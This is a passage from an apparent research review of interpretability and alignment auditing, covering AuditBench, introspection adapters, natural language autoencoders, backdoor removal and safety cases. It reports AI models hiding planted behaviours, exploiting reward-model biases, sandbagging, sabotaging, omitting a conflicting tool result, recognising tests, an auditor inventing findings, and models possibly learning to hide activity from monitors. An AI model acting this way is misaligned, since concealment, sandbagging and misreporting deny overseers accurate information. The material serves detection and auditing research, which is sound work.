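The trend may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an additional training stage that rewards chains of thought for being informative about the model's output. This training improved monitoring in all three models whose chains of thought researchers had deliberately made less informative. A chain of thought that predicts the output is useful to a monitor, but it may not describe how the model produced that output.

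If the link with perplexity holds across sizes, a small model should do less reasoning that it doesn't write out, so methods that study its text should capture more of the computation. Zhang and colleagues found that written reasoning helped the distilled models about twice as much as the full R1 on MATH-500, although R1 had less room to improve. But that difference would also make small models a poor guide to larger ones, where more of the reasoning may go unwritten.

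### What a complete claim about reasoning would predict

A complete claim would have to say which results a model takes from its text and which it computes internally, and then predict what happens when the two disagree. Suppose that a model solves 17 × 6 by writing "10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 42, so the total is". It could now add the written 60 and 42, or it could already have worked out 102 while reading the question. Two interventions would separate these explanations:

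| Intervention before the model writes the total | If it adds the written numbers | If it uses a result from the question |
|---|---|---|
| Change the written 42 to 48 | 108 | 102 |
| Keep the text, but copy in the question's activations from a run on 18 × 6 | 102 | 108 |

A reasoning model might also detect the planted 48 and correct it. The claim should predict how often this happens, which parts of the model detect the mistake, and what the model writes next if researchers disable those parts. Because sampling is random, these predictions are about probabilities, and testing them requires many continuations after each intervention, as in *Thought Anchors*.

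The predictions should also hold for new wordings and longer calculations, and include the model's mistakes. Researchers should compare them with those of a second language model that is given only the text so far and predicts how the solution will continue. If the second model predicts the effects of the interventions just as well, the account of the internals has added little. Researchers should also ask the original model for the total immediately, with no written steps, because a model that normally adds the written numbers may use a different mechanism without them.

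## Finding a hidden behaviour in a fine-tuned model

An auditor can identify a flaw in a fine-tuned model without explaining how the model reasons. The right prompt will often confirm the flaw. To learn which tools help, researchers plant a flaw in a model, give a set of tools to auditors who don't know what the flaw is, and count how often they identify it. A model with a planted flaw is called a model organism.

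In an early test in 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models, the networks that score answers during reinforcement learning, and to hide that it was doing so. Three of four teams of human auditors found the hidden objective. But such a test needs skilled people, and they can take it only once because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an AI agent instead of human auditors, and 56 models instead of one.

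### How AuditBench works

All 56 models come from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. One invents citations about AI safety, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on 3,000 conversations that show it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents in which evaluators discover the behaviour in a fictional assistant, PRISM-4. All the models then play the part of PRISM-4.

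Sheshadri and colleagues report that, at this stage, the models trained on documents described their hidden behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations in response to about 9%. A second round of training taught the models not to disclose it. Half of them received supervised fine-tuning on answers from which another model had removed the admission. The other half were trained with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also uses the original admissions as examples of what to avoid. KTO reduced the rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively.

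The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judges whether any of them is right. The agent audits each target 16 times with each tool.

### Black-box and white-box tools

Black-box tools work only with text. In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the target's answer. The "scaffolded" versions run 20 or 100 varied inputs written by a helper model and return the results together. White-box tools read or change the target's activations. They include SAE features, the logit lens, steering vectors, and activation oracles, which are language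 models trained to answer questions about an activation.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The scaffolded tools give the agent no new kind of access, so the gain comes from making better use of the access it already has. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never tried it.

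White-box tools helped only on the easier targets. On models that learned their behaviour from documents and were then trained with SFT not to admit to it, the five white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the matching models trained on conversations, it stayed at about 34%. On KTO models, the agent did slightly worse with the tools. Steering towards honesty hurt the agent's performance overall because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent investigated those.

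One of the best white-box results concerns a model that criticises AI regulation when someone brings up specific legislation. In the version trained on documents, with supervised fine-tuning against admitting its behaviour, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with SAE features, several of which concerned AI governance. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with scaffolded text completion and prefilling. For the model that flatters Anthropic researchers, no white-box tool helped. With scaffolded user sampling, the target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to test how the model treats such people. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

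A tool can also supply good evidence that the agent fails to use. One hidden behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the known test cases. The SAE features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, yet agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. AuditBench therefore measures a tool together with a particular agent, and a stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same features.

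The scoring is generous because the agent gets full credit if any one of its ten guesses is right. It still failed repeatedly on some behaviours, so ten guesses are not always enough. An auditor of a real model must also be able to conclude that nothing is wrong. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

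False alarms become a bigger problem when developers train the auditor. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditor for concerning findings, and it learned to make them up. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same target and by making half of the training targets harmless. With this training, Haiku 4.5 rarely raised false alarms and scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. The trained Haiku also did well on AuditBench's models.

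### Training a model to report what it has learned

Many AuditBench models described their behaviour before they were trained not to, so information about it must be available somewhere inside them. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that gets a model to report its behaviour.

They start with a model $M$ and fine-tune many copies of it with LoRA, each with a known behaviour. Copy $i$ is $M$ plus a correction $\Delta_i$. They then freeze all of these and train a single further LoRA correction, the adapter $A$, that they can add to any copy. Each training example pairs a general question $x$, such as whether the model does anything unusual on certain prompts, with a true description $y_i$ of that copy's behaviour. Training minimises

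$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{M+\Delta_i+A}(y_i \mid x)\big].$$

The adapter is the same for every copy but the right answer differs, so it has to make the model report whatever $\Delta_i$ has added and can't succeed by memorising one description. A second stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the adapter to make accurate reports more likely than plausible inventions.

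Shenoy and colleagues trained an adapter on about 600 models covering six categories of behaviour, none of them from AuditBench, and then tested it on AuditBench. An agent with this adapter succeeded in 59% of its audits, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best white-box method. The adapter correctly described the hidden behaviour at least once for 50 of the 56 AuditBench models.

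The lead over black-box tools may be smaller than this suggests. Six points on 56 models is a difference of about three models, and Sheshadri and colleagues now report 58.0% for scaffolded text completion, which would reduce the lead to one point. The figure of 50 out of 56 counts a model if any response was right, so it isn't an auditor's success rate, because an auditor also has to pick the right response out of the wrong ones.

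False reports are common. Applied to a model without the behaviours it was trained on, the adapter tends to report some of them anyway. The problem shows up clearly in a test on two sandbagging models, which deliberately perform below their ability. In an earlier game organised by the UK's AI Security Institute, ten detection methods had failed to identify these models reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of their responses claimed some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that do not sandbag. Suppose that one model in ten sandbags. A single response that claims it then raises the probability from 10% to

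$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.330}{0.1 \times 0.330 + 0.9 \times 0.158} \approx 19\%.$$

Many responses together are more informative, and both sandbaggers made such claims more often than any of the other models. But the adapter did not correctly describe what either was doing.

The adapter's answers also tend to describe symptoms rather than causes. On a replica of Anthropic's 2025 model organism, they revealed 16 of the 52 reward-model biases, compared with 2 without the adapter, but never mentioned that the model was aiming for high scores from a reward model. Nine other models had learned to answer harmful requests written in cipher. For seven of them, a summary of the adapter's answers identified the loss of refusals at least once, but did not mention the cipher.

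For small models, the results depend heavily on how familiar the behaviour is. Adapters for Qwen3 models correctly reported new behaviours from the training categories 37.7% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% at 14 billion. But on AuditBench behaviours, the 14-billion-parameter model reached at most about 10%, even with more varied training.

Very small adapters work surprisingly well. In the same 14-billion-parameter model, adding a single trained vector at one layer multiplied the rate of correct reports by 2.38, and a rank-1 LoRA in one layer reached 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter brings out an ability the model already has, much as steering vectors do for reasoning in base models. They have not worked out how the model turns a learned behaviour into a description of it.

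### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published by Anthropic in May. Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is text.

The system uses two copies of the target model. The first, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one word's vector, and it writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, reads only this description and produces a vector. If $h$ is the original activation, $\bar{h}$ the average activation and $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction, the measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

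$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}.$$

A description that told the reconstructor nothing about the particular activation would score 0, and one that allowed a perfect copy would score 1.

Without initial training, the verbaliser writes nonsense, because the model has never received its own middle-layer activations as input. The researchers therefore take activations from the ends of cut-off texts, have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the information a model would need to predict what comes next, and train the verbaliser and the reconstructor on these summaries. This raises the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. In the next stage, the verbaliser writes descriptions and receives a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original activation, while the reconstructor learns to make better use of the descriptions. The FVE rises to between 0.6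 and 0.8.

This reward does not require descriptions to be true, or even readable. Most of the information still seems to be in their ordinary meaning rather than in a private code between the two copies, since translating the descriptions into French or paraphrasing them lowered the FVE only slightly. A more practical problem is that descriptions can contain invented details. Given a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

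Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the NLA descriptions had mentioned Russian long before the answer began, even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they later found such examples in the data.

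In another case, Opus 4.6 used a code tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance, and a graph of features supported this. The model attended to both numbers, but more strongly to its own. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers think it registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

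The audit also looked for signs that the model recognised a test without saying so. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. This flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Even if only one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned an evaluation, the rule would flag $1 - 0.999^{50}$, or about 5%, of ordinary transcripts. In a check of 50 real coding sessions, it flagged two, both about designing evaluations. Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic mostly lowered the rate and never raised it. The rate is therefore useful for comparing tests, but it doesn't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

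Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried NLAs on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the planted flaw from 2025. The model had been trained on invented research describing 52 biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and had learned to act on 47 of them. To succeed, an agent had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting such biases. Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the response, and found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias.

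This result depended on some favourable choices. The NLA started as a copy of the flawed model, so it had in effect been trained on the invented research too. It also read a layer near the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs at a later layer did not produce the words that pointed to the hidden behaviour. An agent that could search only the pretraining data did well without an NLA, because it soon found the invented research there.

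NLAs also take a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so an auditor can't generate one for every token of a long reasoning trace.

### Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning

If individual neurons are as easy to interpret as some researchers argue, comparing them with their counterparts in the base model takes fewer resources than other ways of looking for changes that reveal a hidden behaviour. Shone and Dunlap do this for three kinds of model organism. Some have a backdoor, so a secret trigger in the prompt sets off a behaviour. Some show emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit makes a model behave badly in general. The rest come from work on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data.

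They used the comparison to identify neurons behind the trained behaviour, and they built auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. That would explain why the comparison helps an auditor, since a neuron's role in the base model would be no guide if fine-tuning had given it an entirely new function. For instance, if a neuron promotes words about loyalty in the base model and fine-tuning has made it respond to the name of a country, the auditor has a clue to what has changed.

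The finding agrees with the evidence from attention heads and backtracking, where existing parts and directions also took on new uses. The method requires the base model, or at least an earlier version that the auditor trusts. In the same work, neurons selected without further training steered models about as well as trained methods did. They also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

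An auditor who finds the parts or directions involved in a behaviour may still be unable to switch it off. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models, none larger than 8 billion parameters. They had in mind someone who downloads an "abliterated" model, one whose refusal direction an unknown person has removed. That person could also have added a backdoor. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names.

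Anthropic published six questions that researchers can use to build a probe for detecting models with backdoors. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors by steering models along the probe's direction, but this worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little need for that direction. The researchers also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so a defence may look safer than it is.

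These results show that an auditor can't assume a direction that works for detecting a backdoor will also work for repairing the model. A direction can indicate that a backdoor is active without controlling what the model does next, so the results don't show that the probe fails at its intended task.

### Whether planted flaws are too easy to find

Model organisms may be much easier to audit than models whose flaws arose by accident. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran base and fine-tuned models on the same unrelated text and averaged the difference between their activations over the first few tokens:

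$$\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_j^{\text{base}}\big).$$

Steering with $\delta$ made the model write text that resembled its fine-tuning data. The traces were therefore present even when the prompt had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. An AI agent that could see these traces identified the subject of the fine-tuning far more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

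Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes the traces. If every training example concerns the same subject, a constant bias towards that subject lowers the loss on all of them. Mixing ordinary pretraining data into the fine-tuning set mostly removed the traces. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training.

Sheshadri and colleagues accept that this may make their models easier to audit, and some of their results fit this well. White-box tools helped most on models trained only on documents about the planted behaviour, and hardly at all on models whose training data were half ordinary conversation. Readable traces may also inflate the scores of black-box tools. Scaffolded text completion, a black-box tool, succeeded in 86.6% of audits of the document-trained models with SFT against admissions, probably because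 a model that continues raw text easily reverts to the style and content of those documents.

AuditBench includes some harder targets. On models trained on conversations and then with KTO, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. These results make it hard to dismiss the whole benchmark as too easy, but a planted flaw can be hard to find without being realistic. Nobody knows which of the four training recipes produces flaws most like those a future model might develop by itself.

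Shenoy and colleagues tested whether an adapter could report a flaw that was not the latest change to the model. They used two AuditBench models, each already containing a flaw, as starting points for training new adapters, and never trained the adapters to report those flaws. The adapters still reported them in 8% and 10% of responses, compared with 22% and 26% when the flaw was added after adapter training. Direct questioning had produced no admissions. Much, but not all, of the adapters' ability to report flaws therefore comes from comparison with a known starting point.

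The language switching in Opus 4.6 is a better reply, because nobody planted it. The fault came from mistakes in real training data, and the NLA helped researchers trace it. But they already had transcripts in Russian that should have been in English, and explaining a visible fault is easier than finding one that nobody has noticed.

### Which successes needed a circuit

None of the AuditBench successes required finding a circuit. The black-box tools don't look inside the model, and most of the white-box tools describe activations at a single layer, without tracing how the model produced them or what later layers do with them. Using an introspection adapter means changing the model's weights and then asking it a question. In most of these audits, the decisive evidence came from prompting. The agent used the tool's output to decide which behaviour to look for, then tested for it with prompts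 that gave the target a chance to show it.

Comparing neurons comes closer to explaining the mechanism because it picks out particular parts of the model. With a matched control, it can support a claim about where the behaviour is located. Even then, the auditor can name the behaviour without knowing how the neurons work together to produce it.

The feature graph for the misreported tool result is the clearest use of a circuit in these audits. The researchers already knew what the model had done and wanted to know why. A developer should retrain a model that trusts its own arithmetic too much very differently from one that tries to mislead the user, but both can produce exactly the same text. The reward-model audit also depended on finding a cause. Chatting with the model was enough to discover the chocolate in its recipes, but not to establish that it knew about reward-model biases. An NLA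 established that without a circuit.

A circuit could add most to the search itself when the hidden behaviour is a backdoor. User sampling can reveal a trigger such as working at Anthropic, because the model has learned to write the kind of message that contains it. The model is much less likely to produce a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters. If researchers could trace a harmful response back to the neurons that recognise its trigger, and work out from their weights what activates them, they would have the information that Harabor and colleagues' user lacks. A fair test would give one team of auditors the weights of the base and backdoored models and another team only the ability to sample text, then count how many triggers each recovers in the same amount of time.

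## Can these analyses show that a dangerous behaviour is absent?

An auditor who finds no hidden flaw in a model can't easily tell whether the model is harmless or the tools missed something. This is a problem for developers, who mostly want to know what a model will not do before they release it.

### Parts that stay idle during the search

Researchers find a circuit by running the model on prompts they choose, so they find only the parts that do something on those prompts. For example, someone might have trained the model guarding Box F to give up the password whenever a request contains the word "heliotrope", which one neuron detects. If neither the clean nor the corrupted prompt contains the word, the neuron stays idle in both runs. One factor in a connection's EAP-IG score is the difference between the sender's outputs in the two runs, so the neuron's connections to later layers score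 close to zero, however strongly those layers would react if it fired. Ablation doesn't reveal the neuron either, because switching off an idle part changes almost nothing. A circuit can therefore have a faithfulness of 1 on every test prompt and still leave out the backdoor.

Real circuits also usually leave some of the tested behaviour unexplained, and another circuit may produce the same answers in a different way. Researchers can still show that a behaviour is present, because a single transcript in which the model reveals the password is enough.

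Comparing a fine-tuned model's weights with those of its base model avoids part of the problem, because the weights that detect "heliotrope" are there whether or not a prompt contains the word. But the auditor then has to work out which of many thousands of small changes matter, and also has to trust the base model.

### What a safety case needs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and rail. For the password model, the main claim might be that no user without clearance will learn what is in Box F. The developer could support this claim by arguing that the model refuses such users and that a separate program blocks any answer containing the password.

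An interpretability result would normally support one step of this argument, such as the claim that the refusal depends on the user's clearance and not on how the user phrases the request. The safety case would have to set out the assumptions behind that step, including which prompts the researchers used, how much of the behaviour their circuit covers, and that the weights they studied are the ones in use. If the developer fine-tunes the model again, someone has to repeat the analysis.

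The steps also have to fail independently. If the model leaks the password in 1 of 1,000 hostile conversations and the program misses 1 leak in 100, the password gets past both in 1 of 100,000 such conversations, provided the two failures are unrelated. But a user who asks for the contents of Box F spelled backwards might get past both the model's refusal and a program that looks for the exact string. Knowing what triggers the refusal could reveal this shared weakness, but it couldn't rule out others.

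### What a perfect score would prove

Suppose that a tool caught the flaw in all 56 AuditBench models. If the tool's true miss rate is $m$ and each model is an independent test, the chance of this result is $(1-m)^{56}$. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-m)^{56} = 0.05, \qquad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/56} \approx 0.052.$$

A perfect score on all 56 models would therefore be compatible with missing about one flawed model in 19. The introspection adapter described the flaw at least once for 50 of the 56, which by the same reasoning is compatible with missing about 20%. The models are also not independent, because they share 14 behaviours and one starting model. If a tool always got the same result on models with the same behaviour, there would be only 14 independent tests, and even a perfect score would be compatible with missing up to 19%. To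 show that a tool misses fewer than 1 flaw in 1,000, auditors would need a perfect score on nearly 3,000 independent models.

Ordinary testing has the same limit. If the password model refuses in all 10,000 test conversations, the upper bound on its leak rate is about 0.03%. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 300 leaks.

How far a clean audit should reassure a developer also depends on how common the flaw is. If a share $\pi$ of models have it, and harmless models always pass, the chance that a model with a clean result is flawed is

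$$\frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1-\pi)}.$$

For a flaw in one model out of ten, this gives:

| Miss rate | Where the rate comes from | Chance of a flaw after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2% | Upper bound after a perfect score | 0.6% |
| 41% | Agent with an introspection adapter | 4.4% |
| 78% | Average on AuditBench's hardest group of targets | 8.0% |

For models like those in the last row, a clean audit lowers the chance of a flaw only from 10% to 8%.

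### Flaws unlike the planted ones

These calculations apply only to flaws that resemble the planted ones, and small changes in how researchers plant a flaw can matter a lot. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave models of about 1 billion parameters one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines when a conversation turned to military matters. They made 61 models from OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B using seven training methods, and trained 96 more on the outputs of models with the quirks.

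A quirk that a model shows more often is easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until nearly all versions of each quirk appeared about equally often. They then looked for the quirks with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. Success still varied widely with the training method, the quirk and the model.

Most model organisms get their flaw in a narrow round of fine-tuning at the end of training. Szablewski and colleagues also mixed the quirks into the data for one of OLMo's original training stages, which is closer to how a real model might develop a flaw. These quirks were often harder for the tools to detect. The tools did far worse still on most of the distilled models, which had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers.

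Developers make many small reasoning models by distillation, so the benchmarks may be most misleading for the models that researchers want to audit. However, the evidence for this is limited. The quirks have nothing to do with reasoning, and the researchers always distilled from one architecture into the other, which a developer need not do. They also ran the activation oracles and the steering tests on prompts unrelated to the quirks. An auditor who used a related prompt, such as a request for a cake recipe, might have noticed something.

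Testing a deception detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have such examples. A model that writes something false may be mistaken, or may be playing a part it thinks the user wants. Unless researchers can tell these cases from an attempt to mislead, they can't count a detector's misses or estimate $m$ in the formulas above.

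### Turning a mechanism into a proof

The best hope of showing that a behaviour is absent is to use an explanation of a model's mechanism to prove something about its outputs, because a proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) gives such proofs for small transformers that return the largest number in a list.

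One way to prove such a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are $64^4$ lists, or about 16.8 million. A compact proof uses what researchers know about the mechanism to cover them all with less computation.

Suppose that an attention head gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. In a simplified version with invented numbers, let $\alpha$ be the share of attention on the largest number. Each unit of attention there puts the right answer at least $c$ points ahead of any wrong one, and each unit of attention elsewhere sets it back by at most $w$. The right answer's lead is then at least

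$$\alpha c - (1-\alpha)w.$$

With $c = 10$, $w = 20$ and $\alpha$ never below 0.8, the lead is at least 8 − 4 = 4, so the model is right on every list. The researcher can find the lowest possible $\alpha$, ignoring the order of the numbers, from a 4,096-entry table of how strongly each number attends to each other number. If $\alpha$ could fall to 0.6, the lower bound on the lead would be 6 − 8 = −2. The model might still be right on such a list, but this proof couldn't show that it was.

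*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A program called a verifier takes the model's weights $\theta$ and an explanation $E$, and returns a number that can't exceed the model's true accuracy on a chosen distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$:

$$V(\theta, E) \le \text{accuracy of the model on } \mathcal{D}.$$

A poor explanation can make this bound loose or the calculation slow, but it can't make the bound false. For a safety case, that is a great advantage over a circuit diagram, whose errors may go unnoticed. The explanation also doesn't have to be the only one that fits, since any explanation that produces a tight bound is enough. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding more of the mechanism makes proofs shorter, and they used the tightness of the bounds to grade their explanations.

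Their transformers have one layer and no MLP blocks. Even with models this simple, they could barely shorten the part of the proof about what the head writes to the output, and they learned nothing qualitatively new about the models from the proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* cites later work on the method by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025. The one-layer models are far simpler than a fine-tuned Llama with 32 layers, an MLP block in each, and text as its input.

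The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation captures the main pattern in a weight matrix and leaves a remainder with no obvious structure. Suppose the remainder contributes 10,000 terms of size 0.01 to an output. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all have the same sign and add up to 100 in size. Errors from one layer then feed into the next, and the bound soon becomes too loose to be useful.

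The paper suggests settling for guarantees about the typical case. This might allow proofs about larger models, but it would weaken them in the cases that matter for safety. Planting a backdoor puts structure into the remainder, so the assumption that the remainder's terms cancel could fail on inputs that contain the trigger.

Even a tight bound on average accuracy might not be enough. If a proof shows that the password model behaves correctly on at least 99% of possible requests, a hostile user can look for requests where it fails. The developer would need a proof that covers every request, and a mathematical definition of the forbidden behaviour. Such a definition is easy to write for outputting a particular string, but nobody has a comparable one for deceiving a user.

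### Refuting a claim that something is gone

Evidence from a model's internals is much better suited to disproving a claim of absence than to proving one. Unlearning methods, for example, train a model to forget hazardous knowledge. After this training, the model does poorly on questions about the subject, but it would also do poorly if it still had the knowledge and something now kept it from using it. A developer who concludes from the scores that the knowledge is gone may therefore be wrong.

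In their second case study, Shone and Dunlap examined the neurons of publicly available models that had undergone such training, to see how each family of methods lowered the scores. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Shone and Dunlap compare the mechanism to a backdoor, in which a trigger sets off a learned response that spoils the answer.

Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. Standard tests could suggest that a model had forgotten something, but changing the questions and using strategic prompts showed that it hadn't. Refuting the claim therefore didn't require looking inside the model. The neuron analysis adds an explanation of how the knowledge is hidden, which is a reason to expect it to come back under untested conditions.

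Barez and colleagues describe a related argument that safety training often suppresses what a model can do without removing it, and that later fine-tuning on an unrelated task may accidentally undo the suppression. They also describe PISCES, a method that uses SAE features to find the weights associated with a concept and then edits those weights directly. It brought accuracy on the targeted concepts close to chance while mostly preserving other abilities. PISCES may have removed the knowledge, but near-chance accuracy alone can't establish this, because a model that hides its knowledge can score equally badly.

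Controlling what a model learns may be a better way to support a claim of absence. The survey describes work by O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered one hazardous subject out of the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models stayed resistant even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning intended to teach them the subject. This is a strong test because the researchers were trying to disprove the claim. However, a model without the knowledge could still look it up if it has a search tool.

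### Five ways to grade an explanation

The survey by Barez and colleagues, published in November 2026, proposes judging every interpretability result on five dimensions:

| Dimension | What researchers check | One possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether scores of importance match the effects of real interventions | Error in the predicted size of an effect |
| Completeness | How much the explanation accounts for | Share of the variance in activations left unexplained |
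| Stability | Whether the result survives new random seeds, settings and paraphrases | Range of results across settings, divided by their average |
| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific | Performance lost when the parts are ablated |
| Human interpretability | Whether the explanation helps people | Gain in how accurately people predict the model's behaviour |

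Many of the circuits found in reasoning models would do badly on stability or specificity, so a developer who reported all five dimensions would have a much sounder basis for a safety case than one who reported only faithfulness. The last dimension, how much an explanation helps people predict a model's behaviour, is also close to what a safety case needs. If people predict the behaviour correctly 80% of the time with an explanation and 65% without it, the explanation has improved their accuracy by 15 percentage points.

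Yet an explanation could do well on all five and still miss a dangerous behaviour, because researchers measure completeness only on the behaviour and inputs they chose to study. A complete account of how the model refuses requests for the password may include nothing about "heliotrope". The survey also acknowledges that its pass marks have little theoretical basis, that the full set of tests may require too many resources for large studies, and that a method that does well on recalling facts may do poorly on reasoning.

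The survey lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. A mostly correct explanation can be more dangerous than none if a developer drops another safeguard because of it. Monitoring a model's internals while it runs also has risks, because there may be millions of features to watch, harmless reasoning can look suspicious, and the model may learn to hide the activity the monitor is meant to detect.

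### Whether interpretability can find deception reliably

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that people can discover the ways to trick a model only by trying them. He suggested that looking inside the model might let developers block all of them systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge it has. A further popular argument for interpretability is that a deceptive model can write whatever its overseers want to read, but its internal computations should be harder to fake.

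Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind once accepted that argument but rejected it in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Nanda wrote that people who make it see the flaws in behavioural tests but overlook equally serious ones in interpretability. The tools miss things, and researchers have no correct answer to check the results against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy, half-learned rules as well as clean mechanisms. Researchers might be able to find evidence of deception, but failing to find it would mean little, because nobody knows whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough.

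Nanda doubts that any current approach can provide highly reliable safeguards for a superintelligent system, where "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Nanda has limited confidence in this forecast about research, partly because large numbers of AI researchers might find something better.

The essay recommends using interpretability as one imperfect defence among several. If behavioural tests miss 10% of dangerous models and an interpretability tool misses 50%, using both would lower the miss rate to 5%, provided that their failures are independent. A mediocre tool that catches models the tests miss can therefore be more useful than a better one that misses the same models as the tests.

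One commenter replied that understanding 99.9% of a model could be enough, because developers could run only that part and leave out the remaining 0.1%, along with any deception in it. Another commenter agreed in principle but said that existing explanations cover only tiny parts of a model and account for only about 20 to 50% of those parts. Nanda might accept the proposal under a stricter definition of understanding, but he worries that SAE reconstructions can carry hidden information in the exact values of their features, and that parts that each make sense on their own may combine in unexpected ways.

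The remaining 0.1% isn't negligible either. If it refers to parameters, it amounts to 8 million in an 8-billion-parameter model. That is about 60 times as many numbers as Sinii and colleagues needed to bring Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics scores close to those of full fine-tuning. So the proposal works only if developers leave out the unexplained part.

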